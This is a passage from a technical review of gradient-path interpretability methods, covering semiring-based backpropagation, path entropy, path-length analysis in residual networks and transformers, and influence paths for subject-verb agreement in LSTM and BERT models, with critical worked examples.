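The evidence is good but limited, because Du and colleagues inferred the components' importance from the design of attention rather than measuring it in the trained model. Depending on where the classifier reads its result, a transformer could also solve the task the other way round, with the repeated token's query matching the first token's key. The researchers did not replace the repeated token's key, or any other component, to see whether the answer changed. Their result shows that the path scores agree with a plausible but untested account of how the model works.

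### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

The second experiment used BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Du and colleagues chose a version with six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. They hid the verb in sentences such as "all the other albums produced by this band [MASK] their own article". They then took the derivative of the log probability of the correct form, here "have", minus that of the incorrect form, "has".

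Every sentence contained at least one attractor, a noun that comes before the verb and differs from the subject in number. In the example, the subject is "albums" and the attractor is "band". The researchers drew 1,000 sentences from an existing collection and used a language-processing program to find the subjects and attractors. They kept the 670 sentences in which BERT represents each of these nouns as a single token. For each layer, they computed the strongest paths through the query, key, value and skip connection, and averaged the results over the sentences.

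For subjects, the strongest path mostly ran through the skip connections until the last layer, where it ran entirely through attention and 76% of the gradient went through the keys. Attractors showed a similar pattern, with smaller values, especially in the keys. Across all tokens, the strongest paths mostly used the skip connection in every layer, and the rest was split more evenly between keys and values. Du and colleagues speculate that keys dominate for the nouns because BERT has to weigh the subject against the attractors when it fills in the verb, and keys help determine those weights.

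Part of the last-layer result follows from BERT's architecture. BERT predicts the hidden verb from the final vector at the verb's own position, and only attention moves information between positions. In the last layer, the subject's skip connection and query both lead to the subject's own final vector, which the prediction doesn't use. The subject can therefore reach the prediction only through its key and its value, whatever the weights are. The new finding is that the split between these two routes favors keys.

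The wiring also affects the comparison with other tokens. Du and colleagues take the difference between the nouns and the average over all tokens as a sign that the pattern is specific to nouns. But in the last layer, every token except the hidden verb is in the same situation as the subject. Any gradient through that layer's skip connection can come only from the hidden verb's position, which the all-token average includes. The preference for keys over values may still be specific to nouns, since both routes are open to every token.

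The 76% average doesn't show whether keys led by a similar margin in most sentences or accounted for nearly everything in some and little in others. The paper also doesn't report how much of the absolute total Z the strongest path accounts for. If the share is large, that path describes most of what happens between the subject and the verb, but if it is only slightly ahead of millions of others, we may learn little about the others from its route.

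As in the first experiment, the researchers did not intervene on the network's components. They didn't block the subject's key in the last layer to see whether BERT still chose the right verb, or compare that with blocking its value. Another experiment, on whether path entropy tracks task difficulty, didn't involve such interventions either.

### The strongest path may not run through the strongest component

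Du and colleagues summarize the BERT result by saying that the subject's keys carry most of the gradient. The max-product method can't establish this, because it compares single paths, and a component's total depends on all the paths through it. Suppose one path through a token's key contributes 5, while a hundred paths through its value contribute 1 each. The method selects the key, although the paths through the value add up to 100. Another path through the key might also contribute −5, which would cancel the first and widen the gap.

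Xiong and colleagues describe the same difficulty in graph neural networks, which process data arranged as a graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each atom has a vector, so a path can run through single numbers (a neuron-level path) or through whole atoms (a node-level path). The strongest neuron-level path may not lie on the strongest node-level path, because many weak neuron-level paths can add up to a strong node-level one. Their path scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation rather than the plain derivative, but multiply along paths in the same way.

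Running the max-product algorithm on whole vectors doesn't solve this. Suppose that a node m holds two numbers and has two routes onward to the output. The output's derivatives with respect to these numbers are (3, 0) along route A and (0, 2) along route B. Two earlier routes lead into m: P affects only the first number, with a local derivative of 1, and Q affects only the second, with a local derivative of 10. The four node-level paths contribute

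- P, then A: 1 × 3 = 3
- P, then B: 0
- Q, then A: 0
- Q, then B: 10 × 2 = 20

A is the better continuation after P, and B is better after Q. An algorithm that keeps only one of them at m has to choose before the earlier part of the path is determined. If it compares the sums of the two vectors, 3 and 2, it keeps A and misses the path worth 20. With vectors, the better continuation can depend on everything that comes before it, whereas with single numbers it depends at most on the sign of what comes before, so storing the maximum and minimum is enough.

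Xiong and colleagues therefore find neuron-level paths exactly but only approximate the node-level ones. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proposes a simpler search for node-level paths in graph networks, describes it as exact, and reports that it outperforms their approximation. Storing only the strongest path at each node is enough for an exact search if each edge's score is a single non-negative number, but not, in general, if it is a matrix.

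One can compare the whole key with the whole value by summing over all the paths through each, which requires only ordinary derivatives. The strongest path also identifies one particular chain of numbers.

### Running the method on real networks

The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of edges, but a network has a great many. DuSell points out that the edges to count are those between single numbers, which far outnumber those between whole vectors. A layer that connects 512 numbers to 512 others has 262,144 edges. DuSell concludes that gradient tracing takes a lot of computation compared with backpropagation.

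Computing all three of Du and colleagues' semirings (the ordinary one, max-product and the one for entropy) for a single sentence could take several minutes on the six-layer BERT, and the experiments took about 10 hours of processor time in total. The method needs access to every weight and every step of the calculation, and standard software doesn't expose all of those steps, so the researchers had to write their own library for computing derivatives. They designed it to be easy to read and extend rather than fast. These times, measured on a small model, don't indicate how long an optimized version would take, but they help explain why the paper's experiments stop at six layers.

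In 2024, students at ETH Zürich tried to implement the method in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, hoping to apply it to large language models such as Llama 2. In the forum discussion *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation*, a PyTorch developer replied that it would be fairly easy to change the addition where separate steps of the calculation meet, but harder to change the multiplication, because PyTorch builds it into the backward formula of every operation. Replacing it in general would mean rewriting all of those formulas.

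Max-product keeps ordinary multiplication, but the additions it replaces can also be hidden inside a single operation. When a network multiplies a vector by a matrix, the backward formula for each input is a sum of products over all the outputs. Max-product requires the largest of those products, but a fast matrix-multiplication routine returns only their sum. The developer suggested a type of number that uses max wherever plus occurs, and showed that it works on x² + x. The two paths contribute 2x and 1, and the program returned the larger value, which was 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 0.1. The sketch kept only the maximum, so it would still need one of the two repairs for negative derivatives.

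The strongest path's score depends on how the software breaks a calculation into steps. For example, y = 2x and y = x + x are the same function, but the first has one path with a value of 2, and the second has two paths with a value of 1 each. Ordinary backpropagation adds the paths and gives 2 for both, while max-product takes the largest path and gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

Maene and De Raedt, citing Du and colleagues, apply generalized backpropagation outside interpretability, in systems that combine logic with machine learning. They use it on logical formulas written as circuits of "and" and "or" steps. Changing the semiring lets one algorithm compute gradients for training or find the most probable way to make a formula true. Their version needs memory proportional to the number of nodes, whereas the straightforward method needs memory proportional to the number of edges,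 which can be as large as the square of the number of nodes. In their experiments, it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the standard libraries PyTorch and JAX. The inputs to these circuits are probabilities, so the max-product version never has to handle negative numbers.

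## Measuring how widely influence is spread

The strongest path is one chain of influence, and finding it doesn't show how much influence lies elsewhere. Path entropy describes the whole distribution, but its definition seems to require a list of every path. A rearrangement removes that need. Because ln(|g|/Z) = ln|g| − ln Z, and the paths' shares of Z add up to 1,

$$H = \ln Z - \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p |g_p| \ln |g_p|$$

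Two totals are therefore enough: Z, and the sum of |g| ln|g| over all paths.

### Both totals in one backward pass

Running backpropagation on absolute values gives Z. The second total is harder, because each path's term mixes a product (the contribution) with a sum (the logarithms of its edges). Jason Eisner introduced a semiring in 2002 that handles both together, the expectation semiring, and Du and colleagues apply it to gradients. An edge with local derivative w carries the pair ⟨|w|, |w| ln|w|⟩, where the second number is 0 if w is 0. The two operations are

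$$\langle a_1, b_1\rangle \oplus \langle a_2, b_2\rangle = \langle a_1 + a_2,\; b_1 + b_2\rangle$$

$$\langle a_1, b_1\rangle \otimes \langle a_2, b_2\rangle = \langle a_1 a_2,\; a_1 b_2 + b_1 a_2\rangle$$

with ⟨0, 0⟩ and ⟨1, 0⟩ as the special values 0̄ and 1̄.

This works because multiplying the pairs for two edges with absolute derivatives p and q gives ⟨pq, pq ln q + pq ln p⟩ = ⟨pq, pq ln(pq)⟩, the pair for a single edge with absolute derivative pq. Multiplying along a whole path therefore gives ⟨|g|, |g| ln|g|⟩, and ⊕ adds these pairs over the paths.

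Take the original two-stage graph, with routes worth 3 and 1 from s to m and routes worth 2 and −1 from m to t:

1. The routes from m to t carry ⟨2, 1.386⟩ and ⟨1, 0⟩. Their sum, ⟨3, 1.386⟩, is the value at m.
2. The route worth 3 carries ⟨3, 3.296⟩. Multiplying this by the value at m gives ⟨9, 3 × 1.386 + 3.296 × 3⟩ = ⟨9, 14.046⟩.
3. The route worth 1 carries ⟨1, 0⟩, and multiplying by it leaves ⟨3, 1.386⟩ unchanged.
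4. Adding the two results gives ⟨12, 15.433⟩ at s.

So Z is 12, and H = ln 12 − 15.433/12 = 2.485 − 1.286 = 1.199. Listing the paths gives the same answer:

| Path contribution | Share of Z | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 0.3466 |
| −3 | 1/4 | 0.3466 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.2986 |
| −1 | 1/12 | 0.2071 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1989 |

The effective number of paths is e^1.199, or about 3.3 out of 4. Signs need care when implementing the method, because Du and colleagues print the second number of the pair with a minus sign in one place and without it in another. Either version works if every edge uses it, but with the minus sign the last step becomes ln Z plus the second total divided by Z.

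### Comparing graphs of different sizes

In the two-stage graph, the first stage splits influence 3 to 1, and the second splits it 2 to 1 whichever route came first. The entropies of the two splits, 0.562 and 0.637, add up to 1.199. Entropy therefore accumulates with depth, even when influence is equally concentrated at every stage. For example, if every stage of a chain sends 90% of the influence along one route and 10% along the other, each stage adds 0.325. Two stages then have an entropy of 0.65, and 40 stages have an entropy of 13, which corresponds to over 400,000 effective paths.

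Path entropy also grows with size in real networks. Du and colleagues found that BERT's path entropy rises with sentence length, since more tokens create more paths. They also trained simple networks of different widths on the same task, and the wider networks had higher entropy.

Dividing the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of paths, corrects the measure for the chain, which then scores 0.47 at any length. But it also lowers a graph's score when the graph has paths that contribute nothing. The contributions {2, 2, 2, 2} score 1, and adding four paths that contribute zero reduces the score to 0.67, although the influence still flows equally through the same four paths.

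Comparisons are safer when the number of paths is the same. The simple networks' task had four random input features, and the correct label depended only on the first. Entropy was consistently higher for that feature than for the other three. Every input to a fully connected network has the same number of paths, so the path count can't explain this difference.

### Do harder tasks spread influence further?

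Du and colleagues expected a network to need more of its paths for a harder task, which would raise its entropy. They tested this on two-layer transformers with four attention heads and vectors of 64 numbers, using sequences of 36 numbers as inputs. In some tasks, the model had to determine whether a sequence contained every member of a given set, or whether two neighboring numbers were equal. In others, it had to sort sequences into between 2 and 36 classes by how many 1s they contained. All the models had the same architecture and the same 36 possible outputs, so differences in graph size did not distort the comparison.

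The researchers measured difficulty by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the correct labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model. To calculate it, they trained each model on growing amounts of data and added up the loss on each portion. A model that learns the rule quickly has a low total. They trained three models per dataset from different random starts and dropped any that did not exceed 90% accuracy.

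The results didn't support the hypothesis. As difficulty rose, entropy appeared to fall among the tasks with two classes, but among the counting tasks it fell and then rose. Du and colleagues speculate that a network doesn't need to focus its influence on a few paths for an easy task, does need to for a somewhat harder one, and has to use more of its paths again for a very hard one. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment doesn't test it. Dropping the models that failed to learn was reasonable, but it removed some of the cases where difficulty mattered most.

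In a second test, Du and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 sentences with one to four attractors, which are nouns that differ from the subject in grammatical number. Among sentences of similar length, the number of attractors had minimal correlation with entropy. They note that the attractor count may be a poor measure of difficulty. Entropy can be calculated exactly with little compute, but neither experiment gives a reliable way to interpret a high or low value.

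### Sorting paths by length

Entropy ignores what the paths pass through. A network with skip connections allows a more concrete description, because its paths differ in length. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to its own input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Let F_i be the matrix of local derivatives of f_i at the input that block i actually receives. The skip connection contributes the identity matrix I, so the derivative across the block is I + F_i. For two blocks, the chain rule gives

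$$(I + F_2)(I + F_1) = I + F_1 + F_2 + F_2F_1$$

Each term is a node-level path. The first path skips both blocks, the next two go through one block each, and the last goes through both. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and a path's length is the number of blocks it goes through.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this picture and used it to study a 110-layer image classifier with 54 blocks. Most paths go through about half the blocks, for the same reason that 54 coin tosses usually give around 27 heads, and more than 95% go through 19 to 35.

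To find out which path lengths carry the gradient, the researchers sampled paths in the trained network. For a path of length k, they ran a batch of images forward as usual and chose k blocks at random. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through f_i at the chosen blocks and only through the skip connection at the others. They then recorded the norm of the gradient at the input, taking 1,000 measurements for each length. The norm fell roughly exponentially as paths got longer. They multiplied the average norm at each length by the number of paths of that length.

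Almost all of the resulting total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Shorter paths carry more gradient each but are few, and the far more numerous long paths carry almost no gradient.

As a check, Veit and colleagues retrained the network from scratch, using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch. The paths in any one batch therefore averaged 11.5 blocks and had at most 23. The error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that training can succeed without long paths, but weaker evidence about what long paths do in ordinary training, because dropping random blocks is also a known training technique, stochastic depth, which could have compensated for some loss. The complete 54-block network could also use everything it had learned from short paths at test time.

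The researchers also deleted blocks after training. Deleting one block removes half of all paths, but for most blocks it made no noticeable difference to the error. Short paths are much more likely to remain after deletions. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand overall, but about one in ten of the paths that are ten blocks long.

### Average sizes cannot reveal cancellation

Multiplying the number of paths by their average size gives the sum of their sizes. The total gradient from these paths can be much smaller, because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel when added. The sampling method measures something like Z for each length, not the signed total.

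Three blocks with one number each are enough to show the difference. Let their local derivatives be 0.5, −0.5 and 0.4.

| Path length | Number of paths | Count × average size | Signed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Paths of length 1 matter most by the sampling method, but their signed total is less than half that of the path that skips every block, because the 0.5 and −0.5 cancel.

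Cancellation can also change which path lengths appear to dominate in a large network. If N vectors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √N times the size of one vector, as in a random walk, not N times. The sampling method then overestimates most at the lengths with the most paths. Suppose each block shrinks the gradient by the same factor, and the sampling method gives a peak at 11 blocks in a 54-block network. That peak is correct if the paths' gradients all point the same way, but the true peak is at about 3 blocks if they point in unrelated directions. Veit and colleagues didn't measure the directions, so we can't tell from their results which lengths deliver most of the gradient.

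The signed totals can be calculated exactly, without sampling. Put a marker z next to each F_i and multiply out the product:

$$(I + zF_n)\cdots(I + zF_2)(I + zF_1) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k S_k$$

A path gains one factor of z for each block it goes through, so S_k is the signed sum of all paths of length k. In the three-block example, (1 + 0.5z)(1 − 0.5z)(1 + 0.4z) = 1 + 0.4z − 0.25z² − 0.1z³, which matches the last column of the table. Setting z to 1 gives the ordinary derivative, 1.05. The marker z must not alter the forward pass, because every F_i has to describe the network as it actually ran.

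Polynomials in z obey the semiring rules, so this is another case of generalized backpropagation. The algorithm stores one gradient vector for each path length. Working backward, it passes every vector through F_i at each block and adds the result to the vector for the next length up. It also keeps each old vector to account for the skip connection. For 54 blocks, this takes 1,485 backward steps through a block instead of the usual 54, which is substantially more computation but far less than listing 2⁵⁴ paths would take.

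*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses the same expansion and confirms that the pieces add up to the derivative that standard software computes, with a relative error of around 10⁻¹⁵. In an untrained network of 48 fully connected blocks, the size of the signed total peaked at paths of length 3, although the typical path goes through 24 blocks. Dividing each block's output by √48 moved the peak to length 0, the path that uses only skip connections. Everett also found that the paths in such networks add up approximately like a random walk. Because these networks are untrained, the peak at 3 can't be read as a correction to the 2016 result, but the shift shows how strongly the scale of the blocks' outputs affects the profile.

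### Width, and what a path is not

How sharply the gradient declines with path length varies between residual networks. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, repeated the sampling experiment on several image classifiers. Long paths carried much smaller gradients than short ones in three standard networks with 101 to 152 layers. In their own network, which was wider and had only 17 blocks, gradient sizes were more similar across path lengths. That network also classified images more accurately than the 152-layer one. Like the original, this experiment measured the gradients of single paths, so it can't detect cancellation between paths.

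Wu and colleagues also object to treating the paths as 2ⁿ separate small networks. A block is nonlinear, so f₂(a + b) generally differs from f₂(a) + f₂(b), and the output of a two-block network doesn't split into four independent parts. The expansion of the derivative is still exact, because a derivative at a fixed input is linear. But its terms don't describe independent networks, because F₂ depends on the input to block 2, which includes the output of block 1. Deleting block 1 therefore removes the paths through it and also changes F₂ on the paths that remain.

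Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) proposed in *Multi-Residual Networks* that the range of path lengths carrying most of the gradient grows more slowly than the network's depth. They compared accuracies instead of measuring paths. A 30-layer network with four parallel functions in each block had a median error of 5.89%, against 6.02% for an ordinary 110-layer network with about as many parameters. But an 8-layer version had an error of 9.28%, against 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer network. The results fit the proposal, but other benefits of width could also explain them.

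### Path length in transformers

Each layer of a transformer also adds its result to a running vector, so the same expansion applies. The path made only of skip connections always passes the gradient on unchanged, but the total gradient can still be small. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) points out that the terms from other paths may cancel part or all of this path's contribution. A single block with a local derivative of −1 cancels it completely, since 1 + (−1) = 0.

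Everett measured how far paths of length 1 reinforce each other in GPT-2, an early language model, using only its feedforward blocks and one fixed prompt. Before training, the blocks' derivative matrices were uncorrelated, and their sum had the size a random walk predicts. After training, the matrices were weakly but positively correlated. Their sum was 1.78 times the random-walk prediction in GPT-2 small and 2.23 times in GPT-2 medium, whereas perfect alignment would have given 3.26 and 4.59 times. Multiplying the number of paths by their average size would therefore overstate the total for length 1 by a factor of about two. This comparison has not yet been made for longer paths in trained models.

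Other researchers study effective depth, which concerns how far layers build on each other's results. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. These contributions often changed substantially when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but changed little when it was in the second half, although second-half layers were still important for the prediction. If late layers barely respond to each other, paths through many of them should carry little influence, but this is inferred from removing whole layers, not from measuring derivatives.

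Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to other models. The ratio of effective depth to total depth stayed about the same as models grew, and versions of Qwen 2.5 trained for long reasoning showed no significant increase in effective depth over the originals.

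Evidence from training losses supports the same conclusion. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to about 200 results from one family of language models. The part of the loss that depends on depth was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They think this is probably because most middle layers do similar work and average out each other's errors, as the members of an ensemble do. This evidence is indirect because different mechanisms can produce the same loss curve. The researchers used small simulated networks to help distinguish between these mechanisms.

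In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) use "effective depth" for a score based on how similar a model's running vectors are from layer to layer, rather than on paths. Models with 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low score as evidence of unused layers. Each running vector contains all the earlier updates, so neighboring vectors are similar even when every layer adds something new. In an idealized model whose layers all make unrelated updates, the score is still below 2.

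The strongest evidence that layers do work together comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. They isolate what a set of layers computes only when all of them are present. For two layers, they run the model's state through both, through each alone and through neither, and calculate

$$U = (\text{both}) - (\text{first only}) - (\text{second only}) + (\text{neither})$$

If the layers were linear, U would equal F₂F₁ applied to the state, which is the contribution of the path through both layers. For real layers, U also includes the effects of curvature, which a derivative misses. Larger sets work the same way, with alternating signs over all the subsets.

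Kim and Lim measured U in seven language models, for every group of two to six adjacent layers, and divided its size by that of the last layer's update. The ratio grew during training in every model and for every number of layers. For six layers in Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.02 to 1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because U combines several runs with opposite signs, so it isn't a share of the update. Deleting U from the model's state damaged predictions more than deleting a random vector of the same size, in all 35 combinations of model and number of layers.

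This result rules out the layers of these models working independently, but it is compatible with short paths carrying most of the gradient. A path through six layers is short in a 32-layer model, and Kim and Lim didn't test longer sets. In Pythia-410M, the joint computation was concentrated in the early-middle layers, which fits the stronger dependence between layers that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama. A small gradient also doesn't prove that long paths are unimportant for learning. Everett suggests that neighboring layers could learn a joint computation through short paths and that this computation could gradually extend to other layers, becoming deep without much gradient ever passing through all of it.

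## Following grammatical number through two language models

Path lengths and entropies describe influence in aggregate. Two studies instead followed a single piece of information, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The model needs this information to choose between verb forms such as "greets" and "greet".

### An LSTM and its gates

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward from each word to the next. The model has two layers of 650 units and learned to predict the next word from Wikipedia articles. At each word, each layer updates its memory, the cell state c, and computes an output, the hidden state h:

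$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The candidate c̃ holds possible new content, and the three gates have values between 0 and 1. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, the forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. Each layer computes the candidate and the gates from its current input and its own previous hidden state. The first layer's hidden state is the second layer's input, and the second layer's hidden state determines the scores for the next word.

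Lu and colleagues treated each of these vectors as a node. A layer's input can reach its hidden state by four routes, one through the candidate and one through each gate. If the verb comes right after the subject, each path crosses two layers, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 paths. Each word between them multiplies the number of paths, because information can stay in either layer or reenter through the gates. There are 6,946 paths in "the boy near the car greets" and 41,561 in "the boy near the car kindly greets".

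The output score is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one, so it is positive when the correct form scores higher.

### Averaging over inputs

The subject's vector represents much more than its number. To isolate the number, Lu and colleagues constructed a number-neutral word halfway between the two forms, for example the average of the vectors for "boy" and "boys". They then applied integrated gradients with the neutral word as the baseline, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. If x is the real word's vector and x⁰ the neutral one, the attribution of path p is

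$$A_p = (x - x^0) \cdot \int_0^1 \Bigg[\prod_{(j \to k)\,\in\, p} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j}\Bigg]_{x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)} d\alpha$$

At every point between the two words, the derivative is the sum of its path contributions. Averaging over these points and multiplying by the fixed vector x − x⁰ both preserve this sum, so the path attributions add up exactly to the attribution of the subject's number. By completeness, that total equals the output score for the real sentence minus the score for the neutral one.

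To find a path's average contribution, one has to multiply the derivatives along the path at each point, then average the products. Suppose a path has two edges whose local derivatives are 1 and 3 at one point and 3 and 1 at another. The path contributes 3 at both points, so its average is 3, but multiplying the average derivatives would give 2 × 2 = 4. The max-product algorithm can't find the path with the largest average in one backward pass, because different paths may contribute most at different points. Lu and colleagues listed every path instead, which is feasible for 41,561 paths.

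### The main path

The path with the most positive attribution had the same form in every type of sentence:

1. The subject's number enters the first layer through the candidate and passes through the cell state to the hidden state.
2. It enters the second layer through that layer's candidate.
3. It stays in the second layer's cell state until the model has to predict the verb.
4. It leaves through the hidden state and affects the verb's score.

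Between the subject and the verb, the local derivative on the edge from one cell state to the next is the forget gate's value. If the gate stays close to 1, the cell keeps almost all of its signal from word to word. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) had already reported this behavior in the same model. In two second-layer units, the forget gate stayed open between subject and verb while the input gate stayed nearly closed. A third unit, whose activity followed the structure of the sentence, had unusually strong connections to these gates. The main path doesn't pass through those connections, but it might lose its signal without them. Their effect appears only in the size of the path's local derivatives.

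The main path's share of the subject's positive attribution falls quickly as the sentence gets longer:

| Sentence | Paths from the subject | Main path's share, singular subject | Main path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| The boy near the car greets | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The boy near the car kindly greets | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

### Does a path with 3% dominate?

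Lu and colleagues consider 3% a large share among more than 40,000 paths. An equal split would give each path about 0.0024%, so 3% is over a thousand times as much. If only half of the paths were positive, 3% would still be about 600 times an equal share of the positive total.

The main path is exceptional compared with a typical path, but 97% of the positive attribution runs through other paths. If the largest share is 3%, the effective number of positive paths is at least 1/0.03, or about 33. The share also leaves out negative contributions, so it doesn't measure how much they cancel the positive ones.

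The path also doesn't have the highest attribution in every sentence. Lu and colleagues calculated how often its attribution was higher than that of a randomly chosen path in a randomly chosen sentence. It was higher practically always for singular subjects, but 91% to 93% of the time for plural ones. If a path has 3% of the positive total, at most 32 others can have more, which is less than 0.1% of the 41,561 paths. The remaining 7% or 8% of comparisons in the longest sentences must therefore come mainly from cases where the path has far less than its average share or favors the wrong verb.

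The sentences in these tests are short. Lu and colleagues speculate that the share keeps falling as more words separate the subject from the verb, until no path stands out.

### Misleading nouns and two neurons

In "the boy near the cars greets", the second noun is an attractor, meaning that its number differs from the subject's. Lu and colleagues repeated the calculation starting from the second noun. With a singular subject, the second noun's attribution favored the correct verb in 82% of sentences when that noun was also singular, but in 23% when it was plural. With a plural subject, the figures were 95% for a plural noun and 6% for a singular one. The model is using the second noun's number even though it is grammatically irrelevant to the verb.

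The second noun's main path has the same form as the subject's. Its attribution is smaller and, when the noun is an attractor, usually counts against the correct verb. The main path's share of the subject's attribution stayed the same whether or not the second noun agreed with the subject. Lu and colleagues conclude that attractors leave the subject's path intact and add an opposing contribution. The opposing contribution is well supported, but a constant share isn't enough to show that the subject's path is intact, because the share would also stay the same if an attractor halved the attribution along every path from the subject.

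Each unit in the second layer's cell state feeds the same unit at the next word, so the main path splits into 650 neuron-level paths, one per unit. Two units consistently ranked near the top, the same two that Lakretz and colleagues had found by setting each unit in the network to zero and checking whether the model still chose the right verb.

The studies reached different results about what the two units do. Lakretz and colleagues found that one unit mattered for plural subjects and the other for singular ones. Lu and colleagues found that both units had high attributions for both kinds of subject, and suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for a unit. The results can also be reconciled if one unit responds only to singular subjects, and its lack of response is evidence of a plural subject.

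Lakretz and colleagues' experiments count against Lu and colleagues' further claim that these are the only important units when the verb directly follows the subject. In such sentences, disabling either unit had little effect on accuracy, whereas disabling ten other units lowered it significantly more than disabling ten at random. The two units rank above nearly all others by attribution, but this doesn't show that the others are unnecessary.

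### Keeping or removing the main path

To test whether the main path was enough for the task, Lu and colleagues "compressed" the model by computing only selected candidates and gates normally and setting all the others to their average values. They used averages rather than zeros because setting a gate to zero would shut it. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| What the model computes normally | Accuracy with a second noun | Accuracy with a second noun and an adverb |
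|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Only the subject's main path | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the second noun's main path | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Lu and colleagues take these results to confirm that main paths account for most of the model's handling of number. The table shows that the path matters far more than a 3% to 10% share might suggest. But the path alone recovers only about half of the full model's advantage over guessing in the shorter sentences (0.20 out of 0.37) and about two-fifths in the longer ones (0.19 out of 0.46). Some of the loss may come from freezing the gates, which normally adjust to each word.

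Removing the path is a less precise test than keeping it. Lu and colleagues removed it by fixing the candidates in both layers at the subject's position, which blocks every path through either of them. By the counting rule above, this blocks 2,152 of the 6,946 paths in the shorter sentences and 12,495 of the 41,561 in the longer ones, so the fall in accuracy to 0.51 or 0.55 can't be attributed to one path. Keeping only those two candidates isolates a single path from the subject, because all the side routes are frozen.

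A model can also score near 0.5 without guessing. With the subject's main path removed in the shorter sentences, accuracy was 0.77 and 0.66 when the two nouns had the same number, but 0.36 and 0.24 when they didn't. Overall, the model chose the verb that matched the noun that wasn't the subject about 71% of the time.

### Patterns in BERT

A follow-up, *Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models* (2020), extends the approach to the six-layer BERT that Du and colleagues later used. If each token's vector in each layer is a node, at least a million paths lead from an input word to the prediction. In a 16-token sentence, for example, a path can pass through any of 16 nodes at each of five intermediate layers, which gives 16⁵ ≈ 1.05 million paths. Counting attention heads and skip connections as separate nodes raises the number to at least 10¹¹.

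The researchers therefore worked with influence patterns. An influence pattern is a sequence of nodes from the input to the output that represents all the paths passing through every node in the sequence. Its contribution is the product of the ordinary derivatives between consecutive nodes in the sequence. Adding a node narrows the set of paths, and when the pattern includes a node at every step, only one node-level path is left.

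To find a strong pattern, the researchers used a greedy search that they call guided pattern refinement:

1. Start with only the input word and the output score. This pattern covers every path between them.
2. Take the token vectors in one layer, and calculate the pattern's contribution with each of them added in turn.
3. Keep the vector that gives the largest contribution and go on to another layer.
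4. When the pattern has one vector from each layer, choose an attention head or a skip connection between each neighboring pair in the same way.

For 16 tokens and eight heads, this takes at most 134 comparisons. The saving comes at a price, because the search never reconsiders a choice. Suppose a word x can reach the output through A or B in one layer and then through C or D in the next:

| Path | Contribution |
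|---|---|
| x → A → C | 4 |
| x → A → D | 3 |
| x → B → C | 9 |
| x → B → D | −6 |

The paths through A add up to 7 and those through B to 3, so the search keeps A. It then picks C over D and returns the path that contributes 4 instead of the one that contributes 9. If it began with the later layer, it would find totals of 13 for C and −3 for D, keep C, and then pick B, which gives the path that contributes 9. The result can depend on the order of the layers. The search can also fail without any cancellation. If the two paths through B contributed 6 and 0, their total would still be less than 7, and the search would again return the path that contributes 4 instead of the one that contributes 6.

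### Mostly skip connections

In the patterns the search found, 75.4% of the nodes that could be either attention heads or skip connections were skip connections. For most words, that is close to the maximum of 83.3%. A path from any word other than the hidden verb must use attention in at least one of the six layers to reach the verb's position, so at most five-sixths of these nodes can be skip connections. The researchers describe skip connections as copying information and attention heads as transferring it between words.

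A greedy search can miss the strongest path, so alone it would be weak evidence for this. But Du and colleagues also found, using an exact search over neuron-level paths, that the subject's strongest path mostly used skip connections until the last layer. The two searches rank different kinds of path, so their agreement makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of the greedy search.

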